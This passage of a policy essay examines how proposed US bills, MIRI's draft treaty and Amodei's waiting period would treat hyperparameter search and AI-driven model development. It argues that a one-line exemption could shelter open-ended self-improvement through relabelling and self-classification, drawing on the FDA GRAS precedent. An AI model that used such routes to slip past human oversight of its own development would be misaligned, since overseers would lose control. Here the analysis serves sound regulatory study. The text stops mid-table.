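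Data-mixture searches are far below this threshold, but the largest developers may be near it. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. On those estimates, losing the AI would cut the pace from 2 times its earlier level to 1.2 times, a loss of 40%. Laying off half the staff would cut output by 50% if output followed headcount, and by less if people spend much of their time waiting for training runs to finish. The comparison is loose because METR measured progress on gradable tasks, while the threshold concerns productivity in software research. Still, it suggests that the threshold can separate RegMix from Anthropic's research without exempting any technique.

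Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds do not bind any company. The red line has no legal force either.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to slow or stop AI progress for a long time, possibly decades. The agreement would limit the scale of training and restrict some research, while allowing approved methods. Governments would locate and monitor existing AI chips. The draft remains an example text for governments to consider.

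A limit on the scale of training would hardly affect a proxy search, because if the target model is small enough to be legal, each proxy is too.

The search makes such a limit less effective, though, because a developer held to a fixed amount of computation gets a better model by searching first. In 2024, a commenter on *A Narrow Path* made the general point that regulating and monitoring large data centers does not easily block progress in algorithms. This is a strong reason for a treaty of this kind to restrict research as well as scale.

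Anyone who restricts research has to decide whether using a method is different from inventing one. A developer who runs RegMix on 17 sources is using a published technique, while the team that turned RegMix into RegMix-D was doing research on how to train models more efficiently. A list of approved methods could allow RegMix and forbid work on its successors. Such a list would make a general exemption for hyperparameter search unnecessary, but someone would have to add each method and keep the list up to date.

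### A bill that asks for disclosure

The mildest proposal in Congress, Representative Whitesides's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would set a condition on the agreements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, signs with AI developers to test their models before release. Under the draft, NIST's director could sign such an agreement with the developer of a frontier system, one of the most advanced, only if the developer agreed to share certain information on request. The bill would not ban anything that a developer does.

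The developer would have to disclose how far an AI system "was utilized to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the new model. The draft gives examples of what NIST could ask for: any figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of this use took place "without human review", and a description of how the developer made the estimate. The test would have to cover the new model's ability to do AI research and development autonomously, and NIST would assess trends in such abilities.

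"Facilitate" is a very broad word. A proxy model that helps set the data mixture facilitates development, and so does a trained filter that removes poor web pages. The draft does not define an AI system, set a minimum amount of use or exempt AutoML. It could cover DoReMi, RegMix and autoresearch if they contributed to a frontier model whose developer had signed an agreement. This breadth does little harm because being covered leads only to a question from NIST. A company could answer that it used 512 small proxies to choose 17 shares of the data mixture and that an engineer checked the result.

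The estimate of use without human review would be harder to interpret, since the draft does not specify what the developer should count. Suppose an agent runs 700 experiments overnight, and engineers read only the 20 changes it recommends and adopt all of them. The company could honestly report that 97% of the work went without human review if it counted experiments, or 0% if it counted the changes that reached the model. NIST could tell which it had counted only by asking for the description of the method.

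Under the draft, a developer that signs no agreement also has no obligations to NIST, and since the agreements concern testing before release, a model that a company only ever used internally might not be covered. The text dates from August 20, 2026, when it was an unnumbered discussion draft with the committee's name left blank. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Whitesides and the sponsors of the other bills will probably have to reintroduce them.

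### A ban on superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would regulate the finished system, not how a developer designs it. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also includes AI that "can easily be modified" to do so, and AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would bar anyone from developing or deploying such a system, whether people or agents had designed its training.

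No small proxy comes close to that definition, and neither did the model that Karpathy's agent improved. Search methods could still affect who is covered because of the words "can easily be modified". How easily someone can modify a model depends on the tools available. If an agent could raise a model to human level across many tasks in a weekend of automated post-training, the model might count as superintelligence before anyone ran the agent. Better automated search would therefore widen the ban, even though the ban does not mention search.

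The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. The summary does not define that phrase. If it covers only the training of advanced models, a developer could keep testing data mixtures with proxies but could not train the target model. If it also covers preparatory experiments, the proxy runs would have to stop too. The definition would also matter to an academic who trains tiny models on the Pile with no larger model in view. People who violate or try to circumvent the pause face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as the forced dissolution of the company.

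An exemption for hyperparameter search would do little for large developers under this bill, because training the target model would still be illegal. It might help small teams by assuring them that their experiments were legal.

MeriTalk reports that the bill was introduced on September 3, but the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the sponsors unveiled it on September 23. The Associated Press gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Casar was still promoting it on November 30. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) mentions that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the bill's chances. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

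### A ban on self-improving models

Representative Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the bill most directly aimed at recursive self-improvement. According to Stan's September 29 article in The Next Web, it would temporarily ban self-improving models and any model that, by itself, alters its central goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. Developers could resume such work only once federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Khanna had not introduced the bill when the article appeared, and The Next Web had not seen the text. Stan relied on a CNBC report based on a summary that Khanna had shared.

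Khanna's own explanation of the ban is narrow. "It's AI that can train itself," he told NBC, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He contrasted this with AI that human beings train and said that nobody can build such a system yet. By that description, the ban would affect none of the systems in this comparison today, because people train the target model in DoReMi and RegMix, Karpathy's agent improves a separate model, and Anthropic's staff still work with Claude on the next Claude.

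The reported wording could be read more broadly or more narrowly than that. A regulator might call Anthropic's way of working recursive self-improvement even with people involved. The company's lawyer could answer that none of its models improves itself, because each one helps train a successor with new weights and stays unchanged. The final bill would have to specify whether "self" includes the next model. If it does, the drafters would also have to decide how much human work exempts a system from the ban, which could make proxy searches relevant again.

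The licensing powers might apply to the search sooner. An agency that licenses the training of a frontier model could ask how the developer chose the training recipe, even if the law doesn't mention AutoML. It could then treat data proportions chosen with RegMix differently from code that an AI agent wrote.

IANS also reports that Khanna said legislation he supports from Sanders and Casar would specifically target recursive self-improvement. Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention self-improvement, so he may have been describing his own planned bill. Khanna also wants an enforceable treaty between the United States and China against self-improving AI, and proposes starting with a working group of technologists from both countries.

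### Calls to limit recursive self-improvement

On September 28 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for binding rules on AI, published *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement by its policy director. In it, Brakel (2026) called on countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe. He was repeating a request by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and responding to a call by several heads of state for international control of frontier AI.

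Brakel did not define recursive self-improvement, set a limit or mention exceptions, which is normal for a statement of a few paragraphs but leaves the scope to whoever acts on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* associates full recursive self-improvement with systems "capable of fully building their own successors". A rule written that way would not cover DoReMi, RegMix or most of what Anthropic does now. Brakel wanted companies to limit something immediately, which suggests that he had in mind a broader practice that they already use.

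A definition that requires an AI system to work without people needs no exemption for hyperparameter search, but a company can avoid it by keeping a few people involved. A definition that also covers partial automation raises the question of proxies again.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a federal law, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, gives the fullest account of the speed limit. Amodei distinguishes using AI as an aid in development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. After a company trains a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days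 before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, during which the company could still use the model for safety work. The law would cover only frontier companies.

This rule depends on which model does the searching. A 280-million-weight proxy is not a frontier model, so DoReMi could run at any time, as could RegMix and Bayesian optimization. An agent like Karpathy's could run during the wait if it used last year's model, but not the new one. The new model could take over the work once the wait ended, so the limit would delay open-ended design by the strongest models but not forbid it.

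A restriction on using a company's newest model to improve its successor would cover some hyperparameter-style searches. It would apply if the company asked that model to suggest the next learning rate from a fixed range, even though the help is modest. It would also apply to methods that ask a language model to estimate how useful each data source is, if that model is the new one. An exemption for hyperparameter search would make a difference in these cases, but the company would lose little without it, because it could use an older model or an ordinary optimizer for the same job.

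Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period over time. Tuning a learning rate for a production run might count as "research" or as routine engineering.

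Critics focus on the length of the wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the levels of capability he is worried about. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 360 to 540 days. These totals overstate the delay, because the previous model can keep working on the next one while the newest is idle.

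Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the ideas but doubted that Anthropic would support them in Congress. He said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws. Amodei has published principles for legislation, but nobody has yet turned his waiting period into a bill.

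Under another of his principles, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This rule would cover gains from a better data mixture, which a cap on computation would miss because the mixture raises capability without adding computation. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for the thresholds.

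### Exceptions in the existing proposals

The existing exceptions depend on who wrote the code, who approved the work, what the work is for or how large the company is, not on the search technique. Lawmakers who wanted to exempt hyperparameter search would therefore find no wording to copy. For the Khanna and Sanders–Casar bills, this conclusion is based on summaries and press reports, and the full bills could contain an exemption that these omit.

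| Proposal | Standing | DoReMi and RegMix | Code-editing agent | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Published plan | Inside if a proxy's role counts as major | Inside if its role counts as major | Code that people wrote; trivial functions |
| Scientists' red line | Declaration | Outside, because people approve and assist | Depends on what counts as approval | Work with human approval and assistance |
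| MIRI's draft agreement | Example text | Too small for a limit on scale; research limits might apply | Research limits might apply | Approved methods |
| Whitesides's monitoring draft | Unnumbered draft of August 20 | Disclosure on request | Disclosure on request | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | In committee | Inside only if "advanced AI development" includes small experiments | Depends on the model it works on | None in the summary |
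| Khanna's planned bill | Not yet introduced on September 29 | Outside, on Khanna's description | Outside, on Khanna's description | Activities that an agency approves |
| Brakel's statement | Call to governments | Outside, on the usual definitions | Unclear | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | Principle for a law; Anthropic follows a 14-day version | Outside | Inside during the wait, if the agent is the newest model | Safety work; companies not at the frontier |

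## Would a hyperparameter exemption shelter open-ended design?

None of the current proposals appears to exempt hyperparameter search, but a broader ban might need to. If Congress barred anyone from using one AI system to improve another, it could add the sentence "This Act does not apply to hyperparameter search." That exemption would protect much harmless work, but it might also shelter open-ended design.

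### The case for an exemption

Without the exemption, a student who trains fifty small networks to find a good learning rate would break the law. So would a small firm that adapts an open model to sort invoices and leaves a random search running overnight, because in both cases the trial networks are AI systems and their scores improve the network they keep. The penalties could be severe, like the prison terms that Sanders and Casar's bill sets for work on far more capable systems. Khanna's bill would make it a crime to disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

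Such a ban would also achieve little. Every training run needs a learning rate. If the law allowed tuning by hand, a person could train 27 networks, compare the losses and arrive at the same value as a script. If it forbade that too, nobody could legally choose a learning rate by experiment.

Groups with little computing power would lose the most. A large company can compare several data mixtures at full size without proxy models, but a university group that has enough computing power for only one full run depends on proxies to choose a good mixture.

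Many people would probably ignore the rule, since a search on a laptop looks like any other training. Researchers who broke the law every week would soon stop taking the rest of it seriously. Universities, hospitals and small firms would join the largest AI companies in asking for repeal. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand the technology, and a law that banned homework would support his argument. If Congress then fixed the law in a hurry, it might adopt a wider exemption than careful drafters would have chosen.

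The critic of *A Narrow Path* called hyperparameter search a trivial function, and this case starts from that remark. The rest is a strong inference from how the methods work. Any broad ban on AI improving AI needs some way to permit such searches, though exempting the technique by name may be a poor way to do it.

### Step 1: any choice can be a setting

The argument that the exemption would cover too much has four steps. Its technical facts come from published papers, and its legal conclusions are inferences from the wording of the exemption.

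Suppose a developer is planning a target model with the seven-source corpus from the earlier example, which allows 230,230 mixtures in steps of 5%. If it trains small proxies on some of the mixtures and fits a regression to the results, it is plainly doing hyperparameter search.

The definition of a hyperparameter does not limit what the setting controls. The developer adds a quality threshold for each source, with five possible levels, so the search also decides how many poor documents to remove. Combining the 78,125 possible sets of thresholds with the shares increases the search space to about 18 billion candidates, but it still consists of 14 named settings with stated ranges.

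Next, the developer lets a language model write the filters, as in the system that *AutoData* (2026) describes. In each round, the language model writes a program that selects training text from a pool of documents. A proxy model trains on the selection, and the language model receives its score on held-out data with a summary of earlier attempts. The developer can record "filter program" as a fifteenth setting, just as it could number whole training programs.

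Requiring a setting to have a stated range would not exclude programs that do not exist yet, because the developer can state the range as "any text file of 50,000 characters". With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100,000 such files. Nobody could list them all, but a range can be stated without listing every value in it, as with learning rates between 0.000001 and 1.

A better objection is that a search over programs depends on the language model to invent the candidates, because random characters would almost never form a program that runs. In the mixture search, people did that work when they listed the sources and thresholds, and random draws could then find a good mixture.

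Researchers also make this distinction. *AutoData* trains its proxy with "fixed hyperparameters" while the selection programs change, so it does not count the programs as hyperparameters. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, distinguish ordinary optimization within a design space that people have fixed from changes to the system that searches. They would treat a new retry count as weak evidence that an AI system is redesigning itself, and a new editing tool as stronger evidence.

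The project is therefore no longer hyperparameter search once the language model starts writing the filters. An inspector could easily miss this change, because the training code is the same and the project still ends with a corpus and a score.

Some published descriptions of agents' work already use looser language, however. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) claims that its agent, which edits training code, converges to the lowest loss in the "reachable configuration space". *EvoTrainer* (2026) refers to earlier work with specialist agents as "training-recipe optimization". Kahn reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV summed up Karpathy's autoresearch as one editable file, one metric and a time limit, a description that would also fit a grid search that edits a settings file. A company that wanted to call its agents' work hyperparameter search could take most of the vocabulary from descriptions like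 these.

### Step 2: a language model can replace the optimizer

The exemption covers an activity, regardless of what carries it out. In the example, it would still have applied if the developer had asked a language model to suggest the seven shares from the beginning.

This replacement does little harm while people control the list. But a language model, unlike a regression, can write filters. Once it is in place, the developer can switch it from suggesting thresholds to writing new filters by changing a line in its instructions.

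A search can also look ordinary while improving something quite different. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) aims to train a model to propose improvements to language-model development. Testing one proposal takes a full training run, so the model learns from gains that a predictor estimates, and a small number of real runs keep the predictor accurate. RegMix also uses predictions to avoid real runs, but it produces a list of shares, while the newer method aims to produce a language model that is better at improving language models. The paper calls this the ability that recursive self-improvement "ultimately requires". An exemption for "hyperparameter search" would give a court little help in distinguishing the two methods.

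### Step 3: exempt searches can be joined

The developer then adds synthetic data, training text that a language model writes. At first the search sets only the share of synthetic text and picks one of four staff-written prompts. Later the language model writes its own prompts and chooses the topics. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system, ALAS, that goes further. The model plans a curriculum for a subject, retrieves current information from the web, turns it into questions and answers, and fine-tunes itself on them. It then revises the curriculum based on its test results.

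Finally, the developer lets the language model edit the training code, as Karpathy's agent does. If the exemption covers each of these searches, it also seems to cover a script that runs all of them in sequence, because it sets no limit on how many searches a project may contain. People still choose the seven sources and the final score, and approve the target's training run.

| Stage of the project | What the search can change | Who writes the options | Does "hyperparameter search" describe it? |
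|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Shares of seven sources | People | Yes |
| Filter thresholds | Five levels for each source | People | Yes |
| Written filters | Any program that selects documents | Language model | No; the name stops fitting here |
| Synthetic data, with prompts by the model | Topics and text | Language model | No |
| Training code | Architecture, optimizer and anything else in the file | Language model | No |

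Researchers have already used one system for several of these jobs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports what its developers believe to be the first unified demonstration of AI-driven discovery in data, architectures and learning algorithms. Over 1,773 rounds, the system generated 1,350 architectures, of which 105, or about 8%, beat the human-designed DeltaNet. The best gained 0.97 points, though some of that gain is probably luck because it was the best of 1,350 candidates. In a separate test, the system wrote strategies for cleaning pretraining data. Models trained on the cleaned data scored 3.96 points higher on average than models trained on the original data, which is an easier baseline than a corpus that experts have already cleaned.

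The best objection to this step is that combining limited searches still gives a limited search. Ten searches with 100 options each allow 10^20 recipes, but if people wrote all 1,000 options, the software is only choosing among human ideas. Gains from separate searches may also overlap, since a mixture that suits one filter may not suit another. So this step means people no longer choose the recipe, but they still invent the options unless the exemption also covers written programs.

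It would still matter for a law meant to keep people involved. Staff might write the 1,000 options once and then let the script design several successors without revisiting them. Each search would qualify for the exemption, and the developer would make few decisions about the later models.

### Step 4: the developer classifies its own work

The one-sentence exemption requires no application or notice, so the developer decides whether its own project qualifies. Its engineers want to finish the project, and its lawyers may know only what the engineers tell them. In the example, the project can keep its approval without anyone lying. The lawyers approve a "mixture search" when it has seven shares, the team keeps the project's name and software, and nobody asks again whether it qualifies when the language model begins to write filters.

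Self-classification is common in law, as in tax returns, and heavy penalties can keep it honest. A company that risked dissolution for trying to evade Sanders and Casar's bill would have good reason to check its classification carefully with its lawyers. This objection is strong in the clearest cases, but weaker when a project changes gradually and the developer believes its own description. It also assumes that someone outside the company would find out about a misclassification.

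### Ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

Companies have long classified their own work under American food law. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding new substances to food. It exempted any substance that is "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, among qualified experts, based on scientific evidence or, for older ingredients, common use before 1958. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the exemption was first understood to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. A hyperparameter exemption would protect the student's learning-rate search for much the same reason.

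Companies may decide for themselves that a substance qualifies as GRAS, and may sell it without telling FDA. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports in *Food Safety* (2010) that FDA published a list of GRAS substances in 1959 but called a complete list "impracticable". In the late 1960s new evidence raised doubts about cyclamates, sweeteners that FDA had considered GRAS and later banned. FDA commissioned a review of the substances on its list, and from 1972 companies could ask it to confirm the status of others, but each request required a full rule-making. In 1997 FDA proposed to replace this process with voluntary notices, mainly because rule-making took so many resources.

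Companies may never have notified FDA of most of the exempt substances. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis, counts 1,309 notices from 1998 to March 2025. It assumes that companies introduced another 1,000 to 3,000 substances based on their own safety conclusions, without notifying FDA. Under its main estimate of 2,000, FDA was notified of about 40% of the total. These figures exclude 1,740 flavorings that a trade association's panel evaluated.

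FDA has closed 1,215 of the notices. It found the evidence insufficient in 23 cases and stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) point out that a substance can enter the market even after its maker withdraws the notice.

The exemption also came to cover things its first users could not have had in mind. GAO found that companies could add engineered nanomaterials to food as GRAS substances without FDA's knowledge. These materials are made at a tiny scale to obtain new properties. Salt made at that scale has the same chemical structure as ordinary salt, but its physical properties may differ. Similarly, in the example, "filter" first means a threshold and later means a program that a language model writes.

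Reform has been slow. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that FDA had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms. In August 2026 FDA proposed requiring notices for most GRAS substances. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) describes this as a reversal of FDA's long-standing view that mandatory notices would take too many resources. FDA has received about 48 notices a year. At that pace, a further 2,000 would take about 41 years.

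The proposal would require companies to notify FDA but not to get its approval, and they could keep selling a substance while FDA reviewed it. For one year, they could file a short form without the safety data for substances already on the market. A company that sent no notice could still sell the substance, although FDA would be more likely to review it. Ronholm and Hansen call the proposal a "regulatory mirage" for these reasons. They also object to a related exemption for tiny amounts, because several substances could each stay below the limit but do harm together. Exempt searches could add up in a similar way.

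FDA may lack the power to impose the new duty. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), also from a law firm, predicts a significant legal challenge, and Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) lists the agency's authority among the questions commenters will probably raise before the December 9 deadline. According to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. Even if FDA published the final rule in January 2027, the duty would not begin until about September 2028, 70 years after Congress created the exemption.

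The food exemption most resembles an exemption for hyperparameter search in who decides whether it applies and how much the regulator learns, but it is stricter in two other ways. It has a safety test, and for newer substances a company needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as for an additive that requires approval, according to Mondaq's *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* (2026). An exemption for hyperparameter search would name a technique and require no evidence of safety. A food ingredient also tends to stay the same after a company has classified it, whereas a developer can widen a search overnight.

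Other differences favour the AI exemption. FDA estimates that its proposal would affect about 12,400 firms, while the agency in Khanna's plan would focus on four companies, which inspectors could watch much more closely. The food record does not show that most of the undisclosed ingredients are harmful. FDA could not quantify the benefits of mandatory notice, and its 23 findings of insufficient evidence come from notices that companies chose to send. The food exemption is one case, so it cannot show how often exemptions grow in this way, but it shows that a regulator can lose sight of an exempt activity for decades without anyone breaking the law.

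### Courts, conditions and limited gains

Defenders of the exemption could reply that courts and agencies look at what people do, whatever they call it. After adverse events, for example, FDA has concluded that some uses in food that companies had treated as generally recognized as safe (GRAS) did not qualify. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as saying his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which offers a similar test of substance for AI. A judge who applied that test would ask whether AI or humans did the developing, so a developer that numbered its agent's training programs and called the number a hyperparameter would probably lose.

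This reply is less convincing for the stage at which a language model writes filters and people do everything else. Experts could disagree in good faith about that case, as they did about whether autoresearch was AutoML. US courts also traditionally resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so an unclear exemption would be more useful to a developer if the law carried prison terms. And courts decide only the cases that reach them, so someone would first have to find out what the developer had done.

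Congress could also attach conditions, such as a duty to notify an agency or a limit on what the search may change. This is the best of the replies, because a condition could address any of the four steps, but it means that the words "hyperparameter search" are not enough on their own. Whether suitable conditions exist depends on what can be drafted and inspected. The food case suggests that Congress should put them in the original law, since FDA is trying to add a duty to notify decades later and lawyers doubt that it can.

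A search over a fixed list gains little, and DoReMi's shares had stopped changing by the third round. This shows that such searches are safe to exempt, but not that an exemption would stay limited to them.

Li, Li and Li review the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own tools while the underlying language model stays the same. The agent's changes are not limited to a fixed list of options. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%. Its changes included a way to replace a short piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and automatic summaries of long conversations. Two versions of the agent, both meant to edit files more precisely, scored 23.3% and 40.5%. A yes-or-no setting for precise editing would not have captured that difference, which lay in how the agent wrote the code.

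The results do not directly compare a fixed list with open-ended design. A version "without open-ended exploration" reached only 23%, but the phrase seems to mean that it kept no archive of earlier agents to build on, and it could still rewrite its code freely. The experiments also used language models that are now about two years old.

| Step | What survives the replies | Where the argument comes from |
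|---|---|---|
| 1. Any choice can be a setting | Unclear cases, such as filters that a language model writes; a court would probably reject the most obvious relabelling | Inference; *AutoData* and *AutoResearch-RL* supply the practice and the vocabulary |
| 2. A language model can replace the optimizer | All of it, though it does little harm while people write the list | Inference from the wording; published systems already do this |
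| 3. Exempt searches can be joined | People lose the choosing; they lose the inventing only where step 1 survives | Inference; *ASI-Evolve* is an example of one system doing several jobs |
| 4. The developer classifies its own work | All of it, unless the law adds notice or inspection | Inference, supported by what FDA and GAO report about food |

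## Could a narrower exemption be written and checked?

Congress could exempt searches that meet stated conditions instead of exempting "hyperparameter search" by name. Six conditions cover most of what a drafter could use. They limit the search space, the search procedure, the writing of code, the adoption of results without a person's approval, the amount of computation, and the models that may use the result.

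### Limits on what the search proposes

A law could require people to list the search space before the first trial. Karpathy's agent and a language model that writes filters would both fail this condition, because nobody can list programs that do not exist yet. To stop a developer from listing the search space as "any text file", the law could require a person to write out every option that is not a number. DoReMi, RegMix and µTransfer would pass easily.

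The condition would also exclude ordinary practice. If the best learning rate turns out to lie at the edge of its range, an engineer normally widens the range and searches again. The Olmo 3 team had to revise its mixtures because its sources kept changing. The law would therefore have to let developers file a new list. But then a language model could study each night's results and draft the next list, and an employee could file it in the morning. The language model would then design the recipe over a few weeks, even though each search used a fixed list.

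Two hundred settings, each a whole number from 1 to 100, could also encode a 200-character instruction to a coding agent. A careful drafter would therefore require the training program to use each number as a quantity, such as a share or a rate.

An exemption that barred general-purpose models from running the search would exclude Karpathy's agent and Amazon's A-Evolve-Training. It would also exclude a language model that suggests a learning rate from a fixed range, although that model can reach only recipes that random search could also reach. DoReMi's proxy is a language model whose losses determine the data shares, so the law would have to specify how capable a model must be to count as general-purpose.

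That wording could also miss a model that a company trains only to propose improvements to language models, since the company could call it specialized. A company could evade it more easily by asking a general-purpose model for a hundred suggestions and running a random search over them, so that the search procedure is random even though the ideas came from the language model.

A rule against AI-written code more directly addresses the difference between Karpathy's agent and a Bayesian optimizer. Taken literally, it is too strict, because AutoML tools often generate scripts and settings files, and an assistant that corrects a typo in the search program has written code. The drafter could confine the rule to code that changes from one trial to the next. Even then, a language model could write all of its successor's training examples, and the instructions for producing more of them, without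 writing any code.

### Approval by a person

An analysis in the National Law Review suggests that firms should require documented human approval before an AI system modifies itself or builds its successor. The proposal is modeled on financial regulation, which requires broker-dealers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. A named senior employee would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so.

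This would exclude a system that moves its own changes into a production run while nobody is watching. It would also exclude the online version of RegMix-D, unless the law let a person approve the procedure in advance. It would have little effect on Karpathy's agent, because one person could approve its 20 changes in an afternoon without checking the agent's account of the failed experiments.

According to the same analysis, approval works only if the supervisors understand the system, testing reveals how the system will behave, and someone decides while intervening can still make a difference. The last condition is harder to meet when an AI system makes the main decisions about the next model.

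*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". It also warns against policies that treat all use of AI to improve AI as a sickness. A legal test of actual control might be whether the approver can explain each change. An engineer can explain changes to 17 data shares and, with effort, 20 edits to a 630-line program, but explaining changes to a frontier company's whole training code is much harder. Approval is therefore most reliable for the simplest searches, where it is least needed.

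### A cap on computation

A regulator could count a search's operations without understanding the search, which makes a cap attractive. RegMix shows how little there may be to count. The usual rule of six operations per weight per token allows two to compute the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight. For 512 proxies with 1 million weights and 1 billion training tokens each, the total is

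6 × 10^6 × 10^9 × 512 ≈ 3.1 × 10^18 operations,

which is slightly below Liu and colleagues' own estimate. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. RegMix's whole search is about 30 million times smaller.

The formula leaves out the vocabulary table, but correcting for that changes little. The search took about 256 GPU-hours, and an H800 chip can perform at most roughly 10^15 operations a second. The search therefore used at most about 9 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/100,000 of California's threshold.

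The much stricter limits in MIRI's draft treaty would not cover the RegMix search either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. One RegMix proxy takes about 6 × 10^15 operations. The treaty would also forbid groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities, but 16 such chips could finish the entire search in about 16 hours.

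Counting experiments towards a model's training total would not help much. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before its release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A proxy search arguably fits that description, though the recital's examples do not include trials on other models. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. This seems to leave out proxies, which are separate models that the developer throws away.

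Under either rule, RegMix would add a few millionths of 1% to a total of 10^26. Counting the search would matter only if the search were large and the total were close to the threshold. Suppose a target takes 9.5 × 10^25 operations and its search takes 8% as many, as DoReMi's did. Counting the search would raise the total to about 1.03 × 10^26, just over California's threshold.

Congress could set a far lower cap for the search alone, say 5 × 10^20 operations. The µTransfer search on a 6.7-billion-weight model would probably exceed it. Yang and colleagues used 7% of the compute of a pretraining run to tune that model. If the run used 300 billion tokens, as the original GPT-3 models did, the tuning took about 8 × 10^20 operations. Karpathy's agent would stay under the cap. Its 700 five-minute experiments lasted about 58 hours in total, and if each ran on a single GPU, as his system is designed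 to run them, they used at most about 2 × 10^20 operations.

The cap therefore forbids tuning a few named settings but allows rewriting a training program. The figure for the agent excludes the computation that the language model used to generate its changes. Including it would help a little, but a cap would still restrict random search most, because random search needs hundreds of trials, while a stronger model makes better guesses and needs fewer.

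Scarce computation also gives developers a reason to search for better algorithms. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips, China may concentrate on algorithmic improvements that depend less on them. A developer under a cap on computation would have the same incentive.

### Keeping the result out of frontier models

A law could exempt every search whose result does not go into a frontier model. This would protect the student with fifty small networks and the firm that sorts invoices, whatever methods they use. It would also exempt Karpathy's published experiments.

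Under this condition, ordinary tuning, such as setting a learning rate, would remain illegal at frontier companies unless another provision allowed it. The condition could also be hard to enforce. A company could let an agent work freely on a small model, publish the 20 best changes and have an engineer type them into the frontier code a month later. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the published changes still count as the agent's result. If they do, any company that reads about them might be unable to use them. Otherwise, the condition delays the transfer only as long as it takes to write up the changes.

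### Five cases

The table applies the six conditions to the published experiments, with the cap set at 5 × 10^20 operations. For DoReMi it uses Liu and colleagues' estimate for a 1-billion-weight target.

| Condition | DoReMi | RegMix | µTransfer | Language model choosing from a fixed list | Code-editing agent (autoresearch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People list the search space first | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
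| No general-purpose model as search procedure | Meets, unless the proxy counts as one | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails |
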